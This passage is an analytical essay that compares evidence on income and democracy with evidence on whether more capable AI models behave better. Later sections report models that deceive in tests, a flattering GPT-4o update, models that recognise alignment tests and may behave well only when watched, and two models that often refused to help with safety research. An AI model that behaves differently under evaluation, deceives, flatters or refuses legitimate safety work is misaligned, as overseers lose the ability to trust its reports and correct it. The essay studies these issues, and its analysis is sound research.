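| Comparing each country with itself | 0.054 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| The same, using past savings | −0.035 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| The same, using trading partners' income | −0.213 | −0.51 to 0.09 |

Here the ranges for the within-country estimates all rule out an effect as large as the raw comparison suggests, but only the last rules out an effect half that size.

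Fixed effects don't account for causes that change over time or for reverse causation, so Acemoglu and colleagues also looked for what economists call an *instrument*. Like the gym raffle, an instrument is an outside influence, in this case one that changes a country's income but could affect its democracy only through income. They used two, and the last two rows show the results. The first was the share of national income that the country had saved in an earlier five-year period. Countries that save more tend to be richer a few years later, and it is hard to see why saving should change a political system directly. The second was the income of a country's trading partners, weighted by how much it trades with each. If Germany booms, Austria sells more to Germany and grows richer, for reasons that have little to do with Austrian politics.

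They admit that neither instrument is perfect. People may save less when they expect a coup, and a rich trading partner may spread democracy by example as well as by buying goods. They checked the second possibility by controlling for how democratic the partners were, and the results did not change.

### Five hundred years of divergence

If income has so little effect on democracy, it is puzzling that rich countries are democratic today. In 1500, incomes were fairly similar around the world and no country was a democracy, so the correlation between income and democracy must have developed since then. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, among 135 countries, those that grew faster between 1500 and 2000 became more democratic than the rest, with an estimated effect of 0.134. They found no such relationship among 37 countries between 1900 and 2000.

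They attribute this to *critical junctures*, periods of upheaval such as colonization, independence or the end of feudalism that set a society on a lasting path. In the north-eastern United States, Europeans settled on thinly populated land and became small farmers. This society suited representative government, which left room for new businesses. In Peru and Bolivia, a small elite ran large estates with forced indigenous labour and had reason to fear both democracy and industry. The first path led to both wealth and democracy and the second to neither, so the two could be correlated across countries even if wealth didn't cause democracy.

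To test this account, they checked whether historical differences could explain the 500-year correlation. When they controlled for religion, the date of independence and early legal limits on rulers' power, the estimated effect of income fell from 0.134 to 0.047. For former colonies, they also had estimates of indigenous population density in 1500, which mattered because dense populations gave Europeans more people to exploit. The estimated effect fell from 0.136 to 0.025, too small to distinguish from zero, when they controlled for population density, early limits on rulers and the date of independence.

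A companion paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), examined which historical facts predict the country effects $\alpha_i$. Among former colonies, the death rate of early European settlers and population density before colonization were both strong predictors. Where many settlers died, Europeans tended to set up institutions to extract wealth rather than institutions to live under.

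This is good evidence that history matters, but weaker evidence that income doesn't. The figures for 1500 are rough, and every country outside Europe gets the lowest possible democracy score by assumption. Some of the historical variables may also partly result from prosperity. If a colony won independence earlier and limited its rulers' power because it was richer, then controlling for those facts removes some of the effect the test was meant to find. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that income might affect democracy over a century or more.

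To show how small 0.047 is, they calculate that a typical dictatorship in 1500 would need an income of $984 billion per person to become fully democratic. The illustration is a little unfair, because by the same arithmetic the original estimate of 0.134, which nobody thought absurd, implies a required income of nearly $1 million per person.

The companion study and the original agree on when within-country comparisons can mislead. Suppose a researcher compares changes between two dates, where $\Delta y$ is the change in a country's log income and $\Delta u$ is the change in its democracy that comes from anything except income. In a large sample, the estimate will be close to

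$$\beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta u, \Delta y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta y)}$$

The fraction is the error in the estimate, which is zero if the other influences on democracy are unrelated to growth and large if some upheaval changes both at once. Most upheavals one can think of push income and democracy in the same direction, which would make the estimate too high, so they can't easily explain a result of zero. The collapse of communism is an exception, because incomes in eastern Europe fell as its countries became democratic. But when Acemoglu and colleagues left out the formerly communist countries, the estimated effect was still only 0.005.

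### What the critics found

Gundlach and Paldam (2008) replied, in a comment also titled *Income and Democracy*, that the method was bound to find nothing. In their five-year data, the variance of countries' democracy scores is 0.143. Removing what past scores predict leaves 0.061, and removing the country and year effects as well leaves 0.026. Income is left to explain only that last fifth of the variation, which consists mostly of countries' short-term departures from the world trend. When they kept the country effects but dropped the year effects, the estimated effect of income rose from 0.016 to 0.107 and was clearly different from zero.

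Suppose that countries A and B in the toy example had each gained 0.2 in democracy as their incomes doubled. Because both countries moved together, an equation with year effects would attribute the gains to a worldwide cause, which would be a mistake if growth was the real reason. But an equation without year effects could wrongly attribute to income the effect of anything else that spread between 1960 and 2000. The number of television sets might predict democracy just as well as income does in that test. Gundlach and Paldam are right that an equation with country and year effects discards a lot of information, but they go too far in saying that it *cannot* find an effect of income, because other researchers have kept both and found one.

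A further reply, *A Farewell to Critical Junctures*, used prehistoric differences in plants, animals and geography as an instrument for modern income and found a large long-run effect on democracy. This instrument is less convincing than trade, because conditions that shaped thousands of years of farming could also have shaped government through routes other than income.

Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, tested whether an average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. They kept country and year effects in the model but let the effect of income on democracy differ between former colonies and countries that were never colonized. In five-year data, the effect was 0.080 in countries that were never colonized and 0.118 lower in former colonies, making it slightly negative there (−0.038). In ten-year data, the effects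 in the two groups were 0.190 and −0.057. The negative effect was strongest in former colonies whose rulers had faced no legal limits in 1900.

A plausible reason for the difference is that people who grow richer may demand more say if institutions are already fairly open. But growth may protect a small elite that controls the state, because people with more to lose are less willing to risk a revolt. The result also held up under many checks, and a revised version, *Income and democracy*, appeared in 2014 in the *American Economic Review*, which had published the original study.

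There is less evidence for the positive effect. The trade instrument confirmed the negative effect in former colonies but was too weak to use in the 44 countries that were never colonized. The result for those countries depends on fixed effects, so a cause that changed over time could still be responsible. Many of them are European, and the prospect of joining the European Community may have encouraged both growth and democracy in some. Acemoglu and colleagues had already noticed a positive relationship within western Europe after the war, but it disappeared when they used the Polity index or a longer period.

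The strongest reply may be that earlier studies looked at too short a period. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, used the same equation, with country and year effects, and also found no effect of income on democracy for 1960 to 2000. He then went back to 1820 and studied only countries that were not yet democracies. Including countries with a perfect democracy score could hide an effect, since they cannot become more democratic as they get richer. The effect of income was still almost zero in yearly data and a statistically insignificant 0.03 in five-year data, but it was 0.13 in ten-year data and 0.22 in twenty-year data, both clearly positive.

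In Treisman's account, development builds pressure for democracy that has little effect until a dictator leaves. Under Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain from 1939 to 1975, income per head quadrupled and the number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million, but the regime stayed brutal. A few years after Franco died, Spain had one of the highest democracy ratings in the world. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income rose above $6,000 per head. In the decade after they left, 16 of their countries became more democratic, and the average gain was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

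The list is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes Hitler, after whom the Allies rebuilt West German politics, and three communist leaders whose regimes all fell in the same few months of 1989. Treisman's regressions are better evidence because their year effects control for such waves. In ten-year data, the long-run effect of income was 0.17 where a leader had recently left and 0.05 where he had stayed.

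In his later review, Treisman estimates that a non-democracy with an income of $10,000 per head is 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce competitive elections within twenty years. For a change to full liberal democracy, the difference is only 23 points and much less certain. He also finds that colonial history and the origin of a country's legal system together predict less than a fifth of the variation in today's regimes. That is a problem for the view that events centuries ago explain most of this variation. Panama and Indonesia had some of the colonial conditions that, on this view, should have led to lasting dictatorship, but both have been democracies for decades.

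The dispute has narrowed but isn't settled. Few of these researchers would still use the raw correlation between countries to measure the effect of growth on democracy. Growth seems to have little effect within five years, at least on average. Over ten or twenty years it probably helps dictatorships become democracies, though how much depends on a country's history and on whether its ruler leaves. Even this finding relies on fixed effects, which don't rule out that a slow change, such as the spread of schools or cities, might have caused both the growth and the democracy.

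The human record therefore supports a weaker premise than Aaronson and Sumner need for their argument about AI. It suggests that growing capability sometimes helps, slowly and under the right conditions, and it concerns forms of government rather than kindness.

### The same comparison for AI developers

AI developers differ in lasting ways too, for example in their money, the size of their safety teams and their ideas about how a model should behave. The 24-model study by Petrova and Burden includes the score of every model, so one can ask how much of the pattern lies between companies and how much within them. They counted a response as a pass if it scored at least 4 out of 5. Averaging their published pass rates by developer gives:

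| Developer | Models | Average pass rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 86.6% | 79.9%–90.0% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 74.3% | 64.0%–87.1% |
| xAI | 1 | 66.7% | – |
| Moonshot | 1 | 66.6% | – |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 65.9% | – |
| Google | 4 | 64.6% | 61.1%–70.9% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 57.1% | 52.7%–65.6% |
| Meta | 3 | 54.3% | 50.6%–57.4% |
| Mistral | 3 | 45.5% | 42.8%–49.1% |

Anthropic's worst model beats every model from another company except GPT-5.2, and Mistral's best model scores below every other company's worst. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in pass rates. Some of that is due to the small sample, since sorting the 24 models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 35% on average, but the real share is still large. Similarly, Welzel found that broad cultural zones account for 70% of the differences in democracy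 between countries.

Anthropic ranked first, but the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also an Anthropic model. To check for favouritism, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same conversations. Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, GPT-5.2 rated them 0.39 points above and Gemini 0.35, so there is no sign that Claude favoured its own family. The pass rates do depend on the judge, however. GPT-5.2's scores averaged 3.43 against Claude's 4.06, so fewer responses would have passed with GPT-5.2 as the judge. All three judges may also share blind spots, since their makers train them in similar ways.

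The companies' models differ in which kinds of good behaviour they show, as well as how much. OpenAI's models were the best at withstanding deliberate attacks (4.43 out of 5) but weaker on honesty (3.90). Anthropic's were excellent on safety (4.77) but weakest against attacks (3.92). If good behaviour came mainly from general capability, we would expect the most capable companies' models to have similar strengths. Some of the failures are also hard to blame on a lack of ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, averaged 1.56 on protecting private data, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 5.00. Gemini was surely capable of recognising that a stranger's personal details were private, so a better explanation is that Anthropic trained harder for privacy.

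Money and policy may also explain the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Petrova and Burden report average scores of 4.05 for closed models and 3.41 for open ones. They suggest that the big closed developers invest more in alignment training and in hiring testers to attack their models, and that open developers may feel pressure to make their models less restrictive. On average, closed models passed 74% of the scenarios and open ones 56%. Much of this gap is due to Anthropic and OpenAI. Without their models, the averages are 65% for closed models and 55% for open ones. OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS 120B, passed 67% of the scenarios, more than any other open model and more than most of Google's closed ones.

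### Larger and newer models from one company

The fixed-effects step sets aside differences between developers by checking whether each developer's more capable models behave better than its less capable ones. Petrova and Burden don't publish a capability score for each model, so the best substitute is size, or the developer's own ranking if it doesn't disclose sizes. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from roughly the same generation.

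| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 14B: 52.7% | 235B: 65.6% | +12.9 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5 Mini: 79.2% | 5.2: 87.1% | +7.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 (Google) | Flash: 63.8% | Pro: 70.9% | +7.1 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 70B: 50.6% | 405B: 54.9% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Flash: 61.1% | Pro: 62.4% | +1.3 |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Sonnet: 90.0% | Opus: 89.9% | −0.1 |
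| Mistral 3 | Small: 44.6% | Large: 42.8% | −1.8 |

The larger model scores higher in five of the seven families, and the average gain across all seven is 4.5 points. Countries A and B showed no such gain, but 4.5 points is small compared with the 41-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Alibaba's models improve steadily with size, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 53.1%. But Mistral's medium model scored 49.1%, higher than both its small and large models, and Mistral Large 3 came last of all 24 models.

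Seven comparisons are too few to be conclusive. A fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven flips about 23% of the time, and gaps of one or two points are within the error of a test with 904 scenarios. The paired models also differ in more than size. GPT-5.2 is a later release than GPT-5 Mini, so that difference may come from newer training. In the Llama pair, the smaller model is newer (version 3.3 against 3.1), which may hide part of any benefit of size. Companies may also put less effort into the safety training of their cheaper models, in which case even comparing models released at the same time would not isolate capability.

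Gundlach and Paldam's complaint also applies here. If Claude models behave better than Mistral's partly because they are more capable, a comparison within each company leaves out that part of the effect. Capability could therefore explain much of the gap between companies even though the differences in the table are small, but anyone who says it does needs other evidence.

Pass rates differ more between older and newer models than between smaller and larger ones. GPT-5.2's pass rate on the scenarios was 23.1 points higher than GPT-4o's, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 10.1 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's was 8.5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The smaller Gemini gained 2.7 points, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.5 points above the largest Llama 3. In all five cases the later model did better and was presumably more capable too. At first sight, this resembles a country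 growing richer and then freer.

But a new generation of models is a critical juncture in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, because the developer can change everything at once. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, OpenAI could have changed the model's size, its training text, and how it learns to reason, refuse or tell the truth. In the formula for the error, $\Delta y$ is the gain in capability from one generation to the next, and $\Delta u$ is the improvement in behaviour from everything else, mainly better alignment training. Suppose capability has no effect on behaviour, so $\beta$ is zero, but companies that gain more capability also improve their alignment training in proportion, adding one point to the pass rate for every point of capability. The fraction then equals 1, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that each point of capability improves behaviour by one point.

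Year effects cannot fix the comparison because they would remove only what all developers learned at the same time, such as a published technique for making models more honest, and not what OpenAI learned between its own releases. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a case where a developer made a model much more capable without changing its alignment training, or improved a model's alignment training without changing its capability.

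## Selection: which cases survive to be counted

Rich countries would come to be mostly democracies even if growing richer never turned a dictatorship into a democracy, as long as wealth kept democracies alive once they had arisen for other reasons. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) argues that this is roughly what happened. This process is easy to confuse with one in which wealth creates democracies, because both leave democracies concentrated in rich countries.

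### How survival alone can fill a group

Suppose there are 100 poor dictatorships and 100 rich ones, and that no country's income ever changes. Every dictatorship has the same chance of becoming a democracy each year, perhaps because the ruler dies or loses a war. The only difference between rich and poor countries is the chance that a democracy, once established, collapses.

| | Poor countries | Rich countries |
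|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly chance that a democracy collapses | 8% | 0.2% |
| Expected democracies after 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| After 10 years | 13 | 18 |
| After 50 years | 20 | 61 |
| After 100 years | 20 | 81 |
| In the long run | 20 | 91 |

The numbers settle when as many democracies appear each year as collapse. If $a$ is the chance of becoming democratic, $b$ the chance of collapse and $s$ the share of countries that are democracies, this happens when $a(1-s) = bs$, which gives

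$$s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

In this example, wealth only preserves existing democracies. A researcher who arrived after a century might conclude that it creates them, because there would be four times as many democracies among the rich countries.

Przeworski and Limongi measured the actual rates for 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that earned at least half their income from oil. The table gives their figures, with incomes in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The last column shows the results of the formula above.

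| Income per head | Years of dictatorship observed | Yearly chance of becoming democratic | Yearly chance of collapse | Long-run democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 915 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 727 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 290 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 186 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 122 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 78 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% |
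| $6,001–7,000 | 32 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Over $7,000 | 30 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |

A democracy in the poorest group of countries had an expected lifespan of eight years. No democracy collapsed in a country with income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its generals took power. The 32 democracies above that level lasted a combined 736 years, while 39 of the 69 below it collapsed.

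Przeworski and Limongi saw no comparable pattern in the chance of becoming democratic, which rises until income reaches about $6,000 and then drops. Dictatorships in Singapore, East Germany, Taiwan and Spain lasted for years after their countries had grown rich. They also warned that growth can appear to cause a transition that happened by chance. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of ending each year, for reasons unrelated to income, has about an even chance of ending within 34 years. Taiwan's income more than quadrupled between 1961 and 1979, and it held a contested presidential election in the mid-1990s, so its transition could look like a result of growth even if income played no part.

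"Modernization: Theories and Facts" concluded that there are "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies", which is stronger than its table supports. The chance of becoming democratic rises almost tenfold between the poorest group and the $5,001–6,000 group. With that chance held at its average, the differences in collapse rates would raise the long-run democratic share from 14% in the poorest group to 70% in the $5,001–6,000 group. With collapse rates held at their average instead, the differences in the chance of becoming democratic would raise it from 21% to 73%. So the two effects are similar in size up to about $6,000, and survival dominates only among the very rich.

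### The missing rich dictatorships

In *Endogenous Democratization*, Boix and Stokes (2003) pointed out that the drop in the rate of democratization at the highest incomes rests on very few cases. Dictatorships spent only 30 years in total above $7,000, and one of them became a democracy. A second transition would have doubled the rate. We would also expect so few cases if growth *does* create democracies, because most dictatorships that developed would become democratic before reaching high incomes. The exceptions would be unusual dictatorships, kept in place by oil money or the Soviet army. On this view, Przeworski and Limongi found one selection effect but overlooked another in the same data.

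The starting date causes a similar problem. Of the 20 countries with incomes above $4,000 when they entered the data, in 1950 or soon after, 17 were already democracies, so the data omit whatever had made them democratic. Boix and Stokes therefore went back to 1850. Before 1925, they estimated, a non-democracy with an income of $1,000 had a less than 5% chance of becoming democratic in a given year, and one with $3,500 had a chance of more than 20%. After 1945 the effect of income was much smaller, and in the version without other variables it was barely larger than its standard error. The protective effect of wealth on existing democracies, by contrast, was weak in the early period and strong after the war.

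Their analysis of the long series does not control for lasting differences between countries, so old institutions could explain part of the early result. Treisman did control for them, using data from 1820 onward, and also found that higher income helps democracy over ten or twenty years. Epstein et al., in *Democratic Transitions*, sorted regimes into three types rather than two and likewise concluded that the modernization hypothesis "stands up well".

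Boix and Stokes also objected on theoretical grounds. Przeworski and Limongi suggested that wealth protects democracy because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, so a rich faction gains little by fighting for everything when it can have a safe share under elections. Boix and Stokes modeled this reasoning as a formal game and found that, under the same assumptions, a dictator in a rich country also becomes more willing to hold elections. A theory in which wealth preserves democracy but doesn't help create it would need to explain why dictators don't make the same calculation.

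### Backsliding above the threshold

A combined 736 years without a collapse cannot prove Przeworski and Limongi's claim that democracies with per capita incomes above $6,055 "could expect to last forever". If the true risk of collapse were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, a democracy would have an 18% chance of falling within 50 years.

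Since 1990 the income threshold has become harder to defend. Przeworski told Gultasli, in *Professor Przeworski*, that Thailand's is the only democracy to have broken down at a slightly higher income. Turkey's may be a second. Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016) restates the threshold as $8,043 in 2005 prices and puts Turkey's 2010 income more than a quarter above it.

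Hungary may be a third democracy that fell above the $6,055 threshold. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, treats that figure as 1975 dollars and updates it to $35,966, which leaves the United States and South Korea as the only backsliding countries above the line. But the figure is in 1985 dollars, and adjusting it for American inflation since then gives about $18,000. Hungary, whose income Kaufman gives as $25,703, is well above that. However, Hungary's democracy may not have fallen. Kaufman says the country succumbed to authoritarianism, but its government has since lost an election, and Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which voters can remove governments.

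Even if all three count, three collapses among around forty rich democracies over 35 years is about 0.2% a year, far below the rates for poor countries. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, also finds that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, attributes much of the recent deterioration to new democracies with low incomes and young institutions.

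Wealth gives much less protection against democratic erosion that stops short of collapse. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean 2024) describes a study led by the political scientist Rachel Beatty Riedl of 38 episodes of backsliding since 1990. Half of them, including most of the severe ones, took place in countries above the wealth threshold. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes 2024) finds that unequal countries are at greater risk, so a high average income can be misleading.

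The United States is the hardest case because it is much richer than the others. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, it has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*. Przeworski distrusts V-Dem's measurements but agrees that American democracy is "truly in danger". Real Progress' *Democracy Is in Danger, and Not Only in the United States* (2026) reports that he has since admitted he was wrong about the country, while calling it a "black swan".

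The survival theory suggests that capability might help an AI system keep the values it already has without giving it better ones, a possibility the hopeful argument leaves out. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a capable agent with almost any final goal has reason to stop others from changing that goal. Whether this would be good depends on whether the developer got the values right. Przeworski suspects that wealth has a similar effect on governments, making very rich dictatorships more stable as well as democracies, though he has only a few cases, chiefly Singapore.

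### Scientists under Nazism

Selection also affects Aaronson's best-known historical example. He says Nazi professors were mostly second-raters who resented colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. He then lists the brilliant scientists on the Allied side and calls the Second World War a civilization-scale test of the orthogonality thesis.

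But the regime had decided who could be on its side. In April 1933 it passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. Within months the University of Göttingen, then perhaps the best place in the world for mathematics and physics, lost Max Born, Emmy Noether and Richard Courant. Several people on Aaronson's list, including Hans Bethe, Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, left Germany because the Nazis persecuted people of Jewish descent. They could not have joined the Nazi movement even if they had wanted to, so their absence from it is no evidence about whether intelligence leads people to reject such movements.

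A fairer test would use only the scientists who had a choice. Some first-rate ones did resist, notably the Nobel laureate Max von Laue. But two other German physics laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, had publicly backed Hitler as early as 1924 and later campaigned against "Jewish physics". Oswald Teichmüller, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his generation, organized a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Planck disliked the regime, but he led Germany's main scientific research organization until 1937 and went along with the dismissals there. To settle the question, someone would need more than a few names on each side. They would have to rate all the scientists who had a choice by ability, without letting later disgrace lower the rating, and then count how many supported the regime.

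The historian Michael Kater estimates that about 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a much higher share than in the general population. Selection inflates this figure a little, because roughly one in six doctors in 1933 was Jewish and the regime then drove them out of the profession. With them included, the share is still about 38%. Many doctors probably joined to advance their careers, since the expulsions opened up jobs and party membership helped in getting them. That motive makes them less fanatical, but it is hardly evidence that long training had made them less willing to do wrong.

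Part of Aaronson's argument still holds. He also argued that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more thoughtful people, and the Allies did gain enormously from scientists whom Germany and its partners had driven away. Persecution deprives a society of talent it needs, which gives tolerant countries an advantage over cruel ones. They would have this advantage even if clever people were no kinder than anyone else.

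### The release filter

The AI models that the public can test have also been selected. Developers train several versions of a model, test them, retrain the ones that misbehave and release a version that passes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in 2025, describes an early version that was far too compliant with harmful instructions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing this version because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, so test scores for released models don't include the earlier one.

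The filter can also let a bad model through. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later reported that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

Developers see this cycle as a strength. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying that the company can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso adds that alignment has turned out easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. That is a good reason to be optimistic about products, but the released models are a poor sample for judging whether intelligence improves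 values, because the people who chose them wanted well-behaved ones.

A filter can create a correlation between capability and good conduct where none existed. Suppose a developer has weak and strong candidate models, and conduct scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The developer releases a weak model if it scores at least 30, but requires 60 from a strong one because it could do more harm. The released weak models will average 65 and the strong ones 80. This rule is invented, but developers' safety policies generally require stronger safeguards for more capable models. Other rules would have the opposite effect. If customers tolerate bad conduct from strong models but not from weak ones, the weak models that survive will be better behaved than the strong ones.

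Developers had chosen to release all 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study. The correlation of 0.72 therefore mixes any effect of capability on conduct with the effect of the developers' release standards. Comparisons within one company have the same problem if its flagship has to meet a stricter standard.

### When the test becomes the target

The tests themselves become weaker evidence once developers use them to choose or train models. Any score can be split into two parts:

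$$s = v + t$$

Here $v$ is how well the model would behave in real use, and $t$ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a habit of giving answers that the judge likes. Suppose a developer has ten candidates, and $v$ and $t$ vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will score 10.9 points above the mean, but only 5.4 of those points will come from better behavior, and the rest will come from $t$. Choosing that candidate still produces a better model, but the improvement is only about half as large as the score suggests.

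Training on the score can do more damage than using it to choose among candidates, because training changes the candidates. It will raise whichever part of the score is easier to raise. If avoiding the warning signs a judge looks for is easier to learn than honesty, $t$ will grow faster than $v$, and nobody will be able to tell from the score alone.

Developers do work partly this way. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) describes Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over a long conversation and a third scores the result. Rinehart quotes Leike as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that researchers can improve step by step. Leike calls the metric imperfect but extremely useful. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores on Petri fell sharply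 during 2025 while capability rose, and he takes this as real progress. He may well be right, but the scores would also have fallen if the models had mainly got better at passing Petri.

The problem gets worse as models become harder to judge. A filter for good values works only if the testers can recognize bad conduct. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Once a model can write code or plans that its testers can't fully check, the filter may start to select for whatever looks good to them.

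### Models that recognize a test

A capable model can also distort a test by detecting it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory test cycle and cut emissions only while it lasted. The laboratory results were accurate but nearly useless for judging emissions on the road. Researchers exposed the deception by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. If training rewards good conduct only in situations that look like tests, a language model may learn to behave well in those situations and differently elsewhere, without anyone programming it to.

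*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how well models can tell tests from real work. Researchers tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a coding assistant in a simulated AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. To check the simulation's realism, the researchers also used it to run summaries of real tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude. The models could not reliably tell these runs from the real ones, so the simulated surroundings were convincing. But when asked, the models could reliably distinguish the alignment tests from ordinary work, apparently because of the tasks themselves.

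None of the models sabotaged anything, although two often refused to help with safety research. The result is encouraging, and the test was more independent than a developer's own, even though AISI built its simulation on Petri. AISI notes that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would also have produced this result.

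To tell good values from good test behaviour, researchers need situations where the two lead to different conduct. One is a new kind of test that the developer has never used for training or for choosing a release. Scores should hold up there if $v$ has improved, and drop if only $t$ has. Another is real use, where researchers can compare a model's conduct on the same task with and without signs of a test. Researchers can also interfere with the model directly. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports that misbehaviour became more common in some scenarios when the model's internal representations of being in a test were suppressed. This suggests that some of the good conduct depended on the model recognizing the test.

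Measuring how much of the link between capability and good conduct comes from the release filter requires data on the rejected candidates. If the more capable versions already behaved better before anyone retrained or discarded them, the filter could not be the whole explanation. Developers test many of these versions during training, so they already have much of the evidence, but they publish results for only a few.

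## Material security: does wealth soften values?

Wealth could spread stable democracy without changing people's values. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that it does change them, because people who grow up confident of surviving care more about freedom, tolerance and having a say, and a society's values change as these people replace their elders. If they are right, wealth improves values, at least by present standards, and the argument that more capable AI will have better values has a possible mechanism.

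### How security is supposed to work

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) bases the theory on two hypotheses. The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people give priority to what they need most urgently. Inglehart thinks that nearly everyone wants freedom, but that hungry or frightened people put food and safety first. Once they can rely on both, they give higher priority to other things they already wanted. The *socialisation hypothesis* is that people's priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. A man who went hungry as a boy in the 1930s may still care most about order and stable prices in a comfortable retirement.

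Together, the two hypotheses predict that prosperity changes a society's values only after a long delay. Children have to grow up in prosperity before it can shape their priorities, so Inglehart expects the first political effects 15 or 20 years after prosperity begins. The society then changes as younger *cohorts*, groups of people born in the same span of years, replace older ones.

Suppose six cohorts of equal size make up a country's adults. Each has a score, the percentage of its members who put freedom first minus the percentage who put safety first. From oldest to youngest, the scores are −55, −45, −35, −25, −15 and −5, so the average is −30. Ten years later the oldest cohort has died and a new one has come of age with a score of +5. The average is now −20, although nobody has changed their mind. If security had stopped improving and every new cohort scored −5, the average would still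 rise for fifty years.

In this theory, feeling secure changes people's values, and how secure they feel depends on more than income. A good welfare state can make people of modest means feel safe, and a rich country with high unemployment can leave many people anxious. Inglehart and Welzel add in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* that development makes people more independent, materially and intellectually, and that security and independence together lead them to value individual liberty over collective discipline.

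### Following cohorts for 35 years

In 1970, interviewers in six western European countries asked people which goals were most important. Inglehart called people *materialists* if they chose goals such as maintaining order and fighting rising prices, and *post-materialists* if they chose goals such as free speech and more say in government. Among people aged 65 or older, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one, but among those under 25 there were slightly more post-materialists.

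A single survey can't show whether those young people would stay that way or become materialists as they aged, so Inglehart followed the same cohorts through surveys up to 2006. Scores fell in hard times, especially when inflation was high, but recovered afterwards. Most cohorts ended slightly more post-materialist than they began, while the three oldest became too small to measure. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in these countries, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one.

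This is strong evidence that the priorities people form in youth tend to last, but weaker evidence that security formed them, because later cohorts also had more schooling, smaller families and television. The best evidence for security in particular is that the change stalled when security stopped rising. The cohorts born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than the one before them, which Inglehart connects with growing inequality, cuts to welfare and high youth unemployment. Schooling kept expanding in those years, so if it were the main cause, the change should have continued. But Inglehart offered this explanation after seeing the change stall, and there may be a limit to how many people will ever rank free speech above stable prices.

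Comparisons between countries also fit the theory. In the mid-2000s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while post-materialists led by 2 to 1 in the United States and 5 to 1 in Sweden. Russians were well educated and their scientists were among the best in the world, but most Russian adults had recently lived through the collapse of their economy. If capability were enough to change priorities, Russia's ratio should have been much closer to Sweden's.

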